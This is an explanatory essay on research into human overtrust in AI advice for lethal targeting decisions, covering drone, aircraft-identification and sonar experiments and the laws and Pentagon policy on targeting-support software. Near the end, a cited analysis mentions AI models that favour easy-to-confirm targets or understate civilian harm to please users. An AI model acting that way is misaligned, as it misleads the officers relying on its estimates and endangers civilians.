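People who review an AI system's output are supposed to notice when it marks a school or a medic as a target. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how well people resist wrong advice by giving them a simulated armed drone and a robot adviser. When the robot disagreed with their first judgement of a target, participants changed it 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment and 67% of the time in an online one, although the advice was random. The researchers interpret this as a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI in life-or-death decisions. It is unclear whether participants were foolish to follow the advice, because they had almost no way to find out that it was bad.

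### Ticks, tildes and random advice

The laboratory experiment had 135 undergraduate participants. In the simulation, a drone flew to 12 places, some of which held enemy fighters and others civilian allies. At each place, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a tick, meaning enemies, and four carried a tilde (~), meaning civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They had no time limit for answering and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

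The robot then gave its own answer. The researchers had programmed it to disagree with the participant in half of the trials, regardless of who was right. Participants answered and rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. They were never told whether they had been right.

The online experiment repeated the task with 423 adults in the United States.

| | Laboratory | Online |
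|---|---|---|
| First judgement correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept first judgement when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed first judgement when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Fired or withdrew against first judgement when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The 41.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing, but the design explains much of that. The online participants' first answers were right 65% of the time, and the robot disagreed whether or not they were right, so it was wrong in about 65% of the disagreements. Over all 12 trials, including those where the robot agreed, accuracy fell from 72% to about 63% in the laboratory and from 65% to about 53% online.

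The robot's advice also affected people's confidence. When it agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments, although the advice was random and so gave no evidence that they were right. When it disagreed and they kept their answer, their confidence fell by 8 or 9 points. In the laboratory, people who switched to the robot's answer had started out less confident (about 49) than those who kept their own (66), and they were no surer after switching (about 48).

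Holbrook and colleagues report that participants were more likely to change their answer if it had been wrong, and less likely if they had first identified the people as civilians. The researchers suggest that bad advice may therefore be less likely to persuade people to harm someone than to persuade them not to. This would offer some protection against errors by software that proposes targets, but reluctance to kill simulated civilians may not persist in a real unit whose commanders are demanding more strikes.

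### How humanlike the adviser was

Half of the students sat opposite a life-sized humanoid robot, and the others saw a projection of it. This made no difference to how often they changed their judgement when the robot disagreed. The online experiment compared three animated advisers. People changed their judgement in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, 68.9% with a box-like machine that used the same voice, and 65.1% with a machine that gave its verdicts only as text. Conversation therefore raised the rate by three or four percentage points, but a humanlike body did not raise it further.

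The text-only adviser is the closest of the three to the screens that targeting staff use, and people still followed it about two-thirds of the time. This result also helps to rule out politeness as the main cause, because the text-only adviser just displayed "enemy" or "ally", while the talking advisers thanked people for changing their minds and objected if they didn't. People deferred to an adviser more often if they rated it as intelligent, which suggests that they mostly trusted its competence.

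### When it is reasonable to change one's mind

Suppose a person is right with probability *a* and an adviser is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the adviser is

r(1 − a) / (r(1 − a) + a(1 − r))

This is more than half whenever *r* is greater than *a*. For example, if a student is right 72% of the time and the adviser is right 90% of the time, the student should give way in every disagreement, because the adviser will be right in 78% of them. If the adviser is guessing, the student should never give way, because the adviser will be right in only 28%.

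The participants' behaviour was therefore reasonable if they had good grounds to think the robot was better at the task than they were. Online participants did think so, rating its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Participants also gave way to the robot mostly when they felt unsure, which is when an adviser's opinion should count most.

Participants had reasons both to trust the robot and to doubt it. It told them that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. But it also said it was programmed to process this kind of imagery, and in the laboratory it turned towards the pictures as if watching them, although it could not process images. In the practice trial, it agreed with them. Nobody gave them an accuracy figure. The task also favoured the machine, because remembering which symbol appeared on a picture is trivial for a computer with a camera. People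 might trust a machine to do that without trusting it to judge whether a man is a fighter.

Participants would have had difficulty telling that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have realised this because it disagreed half of the time. An adviser who was right 90% of the time would disagree with a typical student in about four of the 12 trials, compared with six for the random robot, and by chance it would disagree at least six times with about one student in six. The students also did not know their own accuracy, and even a perfect adviser would disagree half of the time with a student who was only guessing.

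Other experimenters tell participants more about their adviser. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an image task in which participants were truthfully told that the AI was right 85% of the time. Kahn and colleagues told people how thoroughly their adviser had been tested and trained.

People can also learn from results if they see them. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, had 89 people estimate how much of a display was blue or orange. After seeing a computer's recommendation, participants could revise their estimate, and then they saw the true answer. The researchers measured the weight each person gave to the advice as

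(second estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

so that 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. At first the recommendations were much more accurate than the participants, who gave them an average weight of 0.57. When the researchers made the recommendations worse than the participants' own estimates, the weight fell to 0.32. After the good advice returned, it recovered only to 0.46.

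The usual rule for combining independent estimates weights each by the inverse of its squared error. By that rule, the good advice should have had a weight of about 0.94 and the bad advice about 0.25. These participants relied slightly too much on bad advice and far too little on good advice, so overtrust is not a general habit. But on the first trial with bad advice, before they had seen how wrong it was, they gave it a weight of 0.50. They needed to see results to correct their trust, and people who select targets often don't get results for weeks, if at all.

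Without feedback, people don't always follow an algorithm's advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants did not know how the algorithm worked or how reliable it was. The results suggest that people may stick close to their first belief, especially if they are confident, and may treat advice differently depending on whether it confirms that belief.

### A drone that reported a person who wasn't there

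In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied people supervising several search-and-rescue drones at once. The drones make their own decisions and explain them on the screen. For example, a drone may report that it is flying lower and slower because of mist. The researchers analysed answers from 78 online participants, who each watched one of five recorded missions about 90 seconds long. The questions covered the weather and other conditions, the drones' speed and height, and whether the drones' actions were justified.

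In one recording, a drone misidentified an object on the ground as a person and began to follow it. Viewers got 23% of the mission status right, compared with 62.5% for another recording, in which a drone correctly identified mist. Seven people with drone experience watched all the recordings, and five of them also mistook the object for a person.

Part of this gap probably comes from differences in the video images. People shown the false person made ten comments about difficulty recognising objects, compared with one from people shown the mist. Anyone who accepted the false person would then have got several related questions wrong. The percentages are also rough, because an average of only about 16 people watched each recording.

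The researchers concluded that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment cannot establish this because every recording contained an explanation, so no viewers saw the same mistake without one. The closest comparison is between two recordings in which one of two drones reported something false. Viewers got 39.5% of the mission status right with brief explanations and 32% with detailed ones. Extra detail may have left them less time to look at anything else, since many complained that things happened too fast. Designers can reduce that kind of overload by shortening the text, but viewers could still trust a very short message too much.

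About four in five participants who saw the false person said they had examined the video or wanted to. Requiring operators to look at the footage would therefore not have been enough, because the footage also had to be clear enough to show that the drone was wrong.

### Choosing a terrorist from Facebook figures

Klichowski (2020), in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, gave participants no useful information to check. He told 1,500 people online about an invented phone app that recognises a face and shows how many Facebook friends the person has and how often they post. He then asked them to imagine a police officer in a room with six people, one of whom is a terrorist who will kill everyone within a minute. The officer scans their faces with the app and must decide whom to eliminate.

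Two of the six, C and F, were average on both measures. Among participants who saw only the figures, almost nobody chose either, and 34% chose E, who posted often. The other participants also read that an AI had identified C as the terrorist, and 35% of them chose C, more than chose anyone else. Klichowski assigned people to the two groups at random, so the AI's supposed identification of C almost certainly caused the difference.

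He calls C clearly wrong and choosing it absurd. But frequent posting isn't evidence of terrorism, so those who chose E were guessing too. If the Facebook figures are worthless as evidence, each of the six people has a one-in-six chance of being the terrorist. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI knows something and a 90% chance that it picked at random. The probability is then 25% for C and 15% for each of the others. Since participants had to choose somebody, C was the best choice for anyone who thought there was even a 10% chance that the AI knew something.

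The participants' reasons are more worrying than their choice. Some wrote that advanced AI "cannot be wrong" or makes no mistakes, though nothing in the scenario supported this. Someone who believes that would presumably follow the AI even against good evidence, but this experiment did not test that.

In a second experiment, 55 people watched a humanoid robot with a police badge and a replica pistol choose C, and more than 85% agreed with it. The rise from 35% may be because a robot in the room is more persuasive than a line of text, but there are other explanations. These participants had first watched a presentation about a famous humanoid robot, and the questionnaire asked whether they agreed with the choice they had just seen. Nearly all of them were women aged 19 to 22. Klichowski acknowledges the poor gender balance and the lack of a replication. He did not test whether people would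 have copied a human adviser just as readily.

Some reviewers of Lavender's targets in Gaza reportedly had a similar problem, because they checked only whether the person was male. Without other evidence, a reviewer has to decide whether to accept a name based on how much he trusts its source.

### From volunteers to targeting staff

None of these experiments tested professional analysts on real intelligence. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble military procedures for detecting threats. It tested memory for a symbol, and participants could not replay the pictures. The Kabul strike team had eight hours of video and could have looked up a number plate. The students also made their own judgment before hearing the robot's, whereas people reviewing a target list usually see the machine's answer first.

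The stakes were invented, although the researchers tried to make them feel real. They showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice. Participants reported taking the task seriously. Real stakes might make people check more carefully, or the stress might make them rely more on the machine.

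Love and colleagues point out that forced either/or choices also hide moderate levels of trust, which makes trust look more extreme than it is. Someone who thinks the robot has a 55% chance of being right must either side with it completely or ignore it. In practice, an analyst with that much doubt could ask for another picture or wait. The experiments therefore don't show how many people would have fired on the robot's advice if they could have delayed the decision.

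Three experiments from 2025 used military participants. One of them, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), included a human adviser, which the earlier studies lacked. After three months of working with either a robot or a person, 62 American cadets faced an invented dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. Their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths. Of the cadets with a robot adviser, 49% changed their answer, compared with 48% of those with a human, so people may be open to advice whoever gives it. But only 21 cadets had a human adviser, and the margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer because they had second thoughts.

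In the other two experiments, cadets acted as drone operators. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), an "aggressive" or "conservative" AI influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues gave 36 cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without AI advice. The researchers expected participants with less time to rely more on the AI, but reported that neither time nor advice affected how often participants attacked. Participants felt somewhat less responsible with advice (69 against 75 on a scale from −100 to 100).

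These two results may not conflict. If the AI sometimes recommended attacking and sometimes recommended holding back, these effects could have cancelled out in the average. A better measure would be how often people followed wrong advice. Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft that used such a measure. People assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

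### Possible remedies

In UC Merced's *Study*, the university's own account of the drone experiments, Holbrook calls for "a healthy skepticism about AI". Whether scepticism helps depends on how accurate the adviser is. A student who was right 72% of the time would lose 18 percentage points of accuracy by always ignoring an adviser that was right 90% of the time. It would be more useful to tell people how often the system is right on cases like the one they are judging, if someone has measured this.

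Holbrook and colleagues also suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. Yet participants in the drone experiments had already thought about each target for as long as they wanted and committed to an answer before receiving the robot's advice, and they still changed their answers in most disagreements. Forming a view first may help an analyst who can recheck the evidence, but these participants had only a fading memory of a picture.

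Newer experiments are testing other measures, such as having the AI sometimes decline to give advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the AI abstains on some of the first six decisions, and the researchers measure how readily people accept its advice on the last two. An AI that indicates when it doesn't know might lead people to check its advice more, or to trust whatever advice it does give. More trust would be welcome only if the AI abstained when its advice was likely to be wrong.

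*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) uses a more realistic drone task in virtual reality. Participants classify objects as targets or non-targets while an AI colours the aiming mark red or blue to show its verdict, which is sometimes misleading. The researchers also test a safeguard based on operators' brain signals. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) uses the same task to compare an AI that answers instantly and is right 78% of the time with one that takes about a second longer but is right 90% of the time. Because the researchers set these accuracy rates, they can distinguish sensible reliance from overtrust, which is hard when the advice is random.

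No other team appears to have published an exact replication of the 2024 drone experiments, although the online experiment repeated the laboratory result with a larger and more varied sample. Better AI has not made the findings about people obsolete, because the researchers scripted the machines' mistakes. However, the 35% from 2020 is a poor guide to what people would do today. Most of the public has since used chatbots and seen them make mistakes, which may have weakened the belief that AI cannot be wrong, though large improvements in chatbots may have strengthened it.

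## Aircraft-identification experiments with the public and with cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile, offered them advice, and let them change their answers. These participants could check the advice against the picture, while those in the drone experiments had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against. Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as comparable members of the public.

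### The task

Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer each. The picture showed enough to identify the aircraft in the five easier rounds, but completely hid one of the three features in the five harder ones.

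After most answers, participants received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described some advisers as having had "extensive testing and training" (high confidence) and others as still being tested and trained (low confidence). The researchers also decided at random whether the advice was right. Combining the type of adviser, the level of confidence and whether the advice was right gave eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

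With only two possible answers, advice that contradicts a right answer must be wrong, and advice that contradicts a wrong answer must be right. A disagreement with the AI can therefore end in four ways:

| | Participant switches | Participant keeps first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, right first answer | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| Right advice, wrong first answer | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |

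Participants can accept or reject advice only when the adviser disagrees with them. Comparing how often participants switch answers after AI and human advice shows whether they treat a machine differently from a person, and comparing the confidence levels shows whether they care how well tested the adviser is.

These labels depend on the outcome of a decision, so following a well-tested adviser can count as bias even when it was sensible. The measure is more useful for comparing groups than for judging a single switch.

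### People who know a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched answers, whether the switch corrected a mistake or introduced one. Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, so they switched in up to 46% of disagreements, compared with 58% and 67% in the two drone experiments.

The researchers also scored each participant's background in AI, combining familiarity with the subject, experience of using it and answers to two factual questions. Their statistical model gives these chances of switching after AI advice:

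| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall background | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot recognise its limits.

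The rise is better supported than the fall. According to the published coefficients, the curve for overall background falls to 16% only at a score of 1. Nobody scored above about 0.9, where the curve gives roughly 19%, close to the 20% for people with no background. The sample also contained few experts, since only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both factual questions correctly.

People may also switch less because they are stubborn, not because their judgement is better. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence that judgement did improve. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

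People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Describing the adviser as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. The description had little effect on people who distrusted AI in general, so evidence that a system works may not persuade the people who doubt it most.

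### The West Point results

Kahn and colleagues surveyed the cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed automation bias and algorithm aversion only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
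| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, adjusted (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched after high-confidence advice, AI or human | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after low-confidence advice, AI or human | 4.6% | 11.4% |

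The adjusted figures control for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They are about twice the raw figures, mainly because they exclude rounds in which the AI's advice was right. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 39% of the public's (95% interval 19% to 81%). The cadets probably did better, but their advantage could be small.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI matched its reliability better than the public's did, partly because the cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, while the public hardly responded to this information. When asked their opinions, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public tended to agree.

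The cadets responded reasonably to the description, but this could not make them more accurate, because the "well-tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. An officer who relies on such descriptions would trust a system too much if a supplier or a headquarters exaggerated how well it had tested the system.

The cadets' low rate of automation bias could also come from a general reluctance to change their answers. Someone who ignored all advice would never show automation bias, but would also never benefit from an adviser. The cadets had good reason to trust themselves, because they were right 77% of the time during practice and the advice was right only half the time. Their skill also meant they had more right answers that wrong advice could change. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as during practice, the cadets switched in about 10% of the cases where wrong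 advice contradicted a right answer, compared with about 35% for the public.

Good calibration also means accepting correct advice, but the evidence on this is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, and take this as a sign that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias. But their figures appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant.

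The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about 258 of them. If the cadets' first answers were correct 77% of the time, they already agreed with the correct advice in about 199 of those 258 rounds and had no mistake to correct. The paper counts 229 cases of algorithm aversion, so perhaps only about 30 were refusals to correct a mistake. The similar percentages for cadets and the public therefore don't establish that the two groups were equally averse to correct advice.

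The same paper cites Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion, although Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner. A clearer test would compare the accuracy of people's final answers with and without advice, at several known levels of AI accuracy. People whose trust in the AI was well calibrated would answer more accurately with advice from an accurate AI, and only slightly less accurately with advice from an inaccurate one.

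### Whether training explains the difference

West Point teaches cadets about AI and about making decisions in combat. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and 59% of the cadets had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36% of the public sample, so the difference between the groups may have existed before the cadets arrived.

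One result is evidence against AI education as the explanation. Among people who received wrong AI advice, neither a stronger AI background nor a better practice score predicted fewer errors after the researchers controlled for group. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Still, if lessons about AI had made the difference, the cadets who knew most about AI would probably have made fewer errors. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would help test this explanation, and randomly assigning some cadets to extra training would test it better.

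The public also took the survey three years before the cadets, in 2022, when most people had not yet used a chatbot. By the time the cadets took it, they had had years to see AI make mistakes. The study measures trust in AI, which may well have changed in that time, though Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the aircraft task stayed the same. The public sample also came from nine countries. A group of American students surveyed in 2025 would have made a better comparison.

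Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They came from a compulsory course, so they were not just the cadets interested in technology, but volunteers may still be more careful than their classmates. If the cadets who did not take part had followed wrong advice at the public's rate of 18%, the rate for all 529 would be about 14%, and the cadets' advantage over the public would be less than half as large.

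The experiment also provides limited evidence about behaviour in combat. Defense One (2026) reports one hypothesis that the pressures of battle would make military personnel more inclined to trust faulty advice. The cadets had time limits, but nobody's life depended on their answers, and the whole survey took about 12 minutes. They were not yet officers and had not spent years selecting targets. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an aircraft's identity only after an adviser had offered an opinion.

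### Trainee gunners and serving personnel

The Australian Army Research Centre has published preliminary findings from a test that looked more like combat, though the participants were again trainees. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had trainee officers act as gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. The trainees watched 20-second clips in which someone approached and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and then decided whether to shoot. Text labels like those from image-recognition software were correct in some clips, wrong in others and absent in the rest.

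The labels had no statistically significant effect. Among 54 trainees who saw clear footage, 79% of decisions were correct with right labels, 78% with none and 76% with wrong ones. The researchers then showed darker, blurred footage to another 27 trainees, expecting them to rely more on the labels, but again found no significant effect.

These samples are too small to rule out a useful or harmful effect. With clear footage, the difference between right and wrong labels was about three percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight. Trainees could also see what was happening, and some thought the clips were too slow to create any urgency. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. This AI was wrong often enough to deserve little trust, but the trainees might have reacted the same way to one mistake by a much better system.

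The trainees made serious errors that the AI did little to cause. For clear footage of someone in military clothing with a wrong label, the researchers' model estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision if the person produced a rifle and 32% if he produced an unusually shaped camera. By that estimate, about two-thirds of trainees would have shot a man with a camera. This suggests that trainees were inclined to shoot, although the researchers infer from another breakdown of the results that they hesitated to fire.

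Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested active-duty personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. The 36 participants whose results they analysed did this task while staying awake for more than 24 hours. Software highlighted possible threats, but it missed some and flagged some harmless objects.

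Their accuracy with the software stayed stable as they became more tired, but they trusted it less, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Commanders use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy a suspected threat. A tired operator might be right as often as before, yet lead a commander to send a team after the wrong object by giving it too high a confidence rating.

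The experiment does not show whether the software protected operators from fatigue, because they worked without it only once, while still alert.

Other military studies measure attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Their stated trust in AI for strategic decisions was higher when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control and when there was international oversight. He argues that this contradicts claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The survey shows that officers set conditions for trusting AI in principle, but a tired officer with a list of targets to approve may not apply them. None of these studies measured how often serving targeting staff follow wrong AI advice.

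### When the aid is nearly always right

People tend to catch a smaller share of an aid's errors when those errors are rare. Suppose an analyst checks 50 recommendations a day. If the aid is right 90% of the time, he can expect five errors a day, enough to learn what they look like. If it is right 99.9% of the time, he can expect one about every 20 working days. Nearly every check will confirm the aid's recommendation, so checking will feel like wasted effort.

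*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which describes a scale for measuring complacency, cites an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable. Experts become complacent as well as beginners, so experience with a system does not reliably prevent complacency. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the possibility of an error, because their own experience gives them little reason to expect one.

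People looking for an AI's errors find them harder to spot when the errors are rare, as with the targets in Wolfe and colleagues' searches. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment on labelling data for AI in which participants missed 51.1% of targets on average when only 10% of the items were targets.

Adding reviewers may not help if the majority decides. If three people each independently miss 51.1% of errors, a majority vote will miss about 51.6%. If a single objection triggers a further check, only 13% of errors will get past all three, but there will be more needless checks.

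High reliability may not be the only cause of poor attention. Watching a machine work may be enough to make people lose concentration, whether or not they trust it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that even with an unreliable system, people detected fewer problems than when they did the task manually. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was.

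A more accurate aid can reduce the total number of mistakes even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an aid is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors, which leaves mistakes in 3% of cases. If a better version is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches 20% of its errors, mistakes remain in 0.8% of cases.

If bad weather or an out-of-date database raises the aid's error rate back to 10%, and the reviewer still catches only 20% of its errors, 8% of cases will be judged wrongly. That is nearly three times as many as with the original aid and the careful reviewer. Tests in good conditions would not have revealed the problem, and the reviewer might take some time to notice it.

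Making the aid less accurate to keep people alert would be a poor solution. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time may be worse than no aid. Frequent false alarms can also teach people to ignore real ones. Smith and colleagues call this the "cry wolf" effect and cite a simulated drone task in which people responded less well to alerts from a system with many false alarms.

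*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting mistakes in an AI's output during exercises and recording whether operators notice. If many operators miss the same kind of mistake, commanders could give them a checklist or stop using the AI for that task. In the example of the analyst with 50 recommendations a day, if one error were planted each day, he would see about 20 planted errors for each real one. This would give him a reason to keep looking and let his commander measure how many planted errors he caught.

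The planted errors would have to resemble the ones analysts miss in practice. An analyst who spots a hospital labelled as a tank may still approve a school that an old record lists as a naval building. Staff would also have to withdraw every planted target before anyone could act on it, and make sure the correction reached everyone who had received the list.

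## Rules for AI that advises on targets

Commanders have the same legal duties towards civilians whether a person or a program proposed the target. No treaty deals specifically with software that recommends targets, and the main American policy on autonomous weapons does not cover it. Members of Congress have tried to write rules for it since the strike on Minab, but had not passed any by mid-November 2026.

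### What a commander must do before an attack

The central rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. When in doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school, a house or a place of worship has no military use. Even an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain.

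The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the protocol's main targeting rules as customary law, which binds every state, and the United States accepts the duties of distinction and proportionality. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual used to reject the presumption of civilian status, but since a 2023 revision it has required commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military target.

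The protocol doesn't set a percentage for doubt. An officer who accepts a 90% chance that a man belongs to Hamas also accepts a 10% chance that he doesn't, and the text does not settle whether 10% is enough doubt to protect him. The presumption also applies only if somebody is in doubt. At Minab, the reviewers were confident in the military label, so the rule did not protect the school there, even though it mentions schools by name. The duty to verify is more useful in such a case because it applies even when nobody has doubts.

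### How much checking is feasible

States commonly define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide can do very little, far less than planners who have had a naval base on file for years.

AI makes the standard harder to apply because it lengthens the list of targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. The war's first day had 1,000 targets, reportedly ten times as many as the military could process before Maven.

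Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*, argues that US forces in Iran approved AI-generated targets in bulk without the meaningful review that the law requires. She is probably right if reviewers spent only seconds on each target, because they could have done little more than read the label. But the pace of the strikes does not show how long reviewers spent on each target, because many people can work in parallel and they may have checked fixed sites before the war.

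Giving each of 2,000 targets a half-hour review would take 1,000 hours. Finishing in four days would take 11 reviewers working at any one time, or about 33 across three shifts. If each target needed a half-hour review from each of five specialists, the total would be about 160 people. An armed force that can hit 2,000 targets in four days can probably train that many reviewers beforehand.

A lack of time partly results from earlier decisions about staff and the length of the target list. Judging what was "feasible" should therefore include asking whether the commander could have had more reviewers or attacked the less urgent targets later. If the word meant only what an overworked team could manage on the day, he could reduce his legal duty by cutting the team.

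Software can also make more checks feasible. A program could compare 1,000 targets with a public map overnight, and an armed force with such a program would struggle to argue that the comparison was impractical. But according to another article in Just Security, tools that could support legal compliance or protect civilians remain underfunded.

### Directive 3000.09 and its gap

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. Under the directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

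Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks possible attacks. It applies to a drone that selects a pickup truck and fires at it without human intervention, but not to software that puts the same truck at the top of a list before an officer orders a pilot to attack it, even if the same image classifier made the same mistake in both cases. Other law is no more specific. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that commanders are responsible for their decisions but that the law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI.

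Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "we follow the law and humans make decisions". Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this kind of assurance leaves out how the software affects the decision. They describe an officer who asks for new options because a target is about to move. The system recommends a weapon that is already nearby but has a larger blast radius, and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. The officer then decides whether to accept the risk, based on the system's options and estimate.

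They also list faults that researchers have observed in experiments with advanced AI models. A model might learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones, or give a low estimate of civilian harm because that is what its users want to hear. They give no wartime case of either fault, so these are reasons to test the systems and not evidence that the faults have killed anyone.

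The 2023 version of the directive was apparently still in force in mid-November 2026. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June ordering the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed writing the 2023 policy into law, which would stop the Pentagon from dropping the existing rules for autonomous weapons on its own but would not necessarily extend them to target lists.

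### One set of rules or two

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides targeting into four phases, which are setting goals, developing a list of targets, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only during the attack, whereas decision-support systems can affect several phases. A rule about the attack would not have saved the school in Minab, because it was already mislabeled in the target database.

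An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack at once, whereas a wrong recommendation from a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. That gives people a chance to catch the error, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that they may become passive approvers. Lawyers ask whether the user of an autonomous weapon can foresee and control what it will do, while for decision support they ask whether people rely too much on software for judgements that the law expects people to make.

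The distinction between AI that advises on targets and an autonomous weapon can blur in practice. If an officer spends five seconds on each recommendation and approves them all, the result is much the same as with an autonomous weapon.

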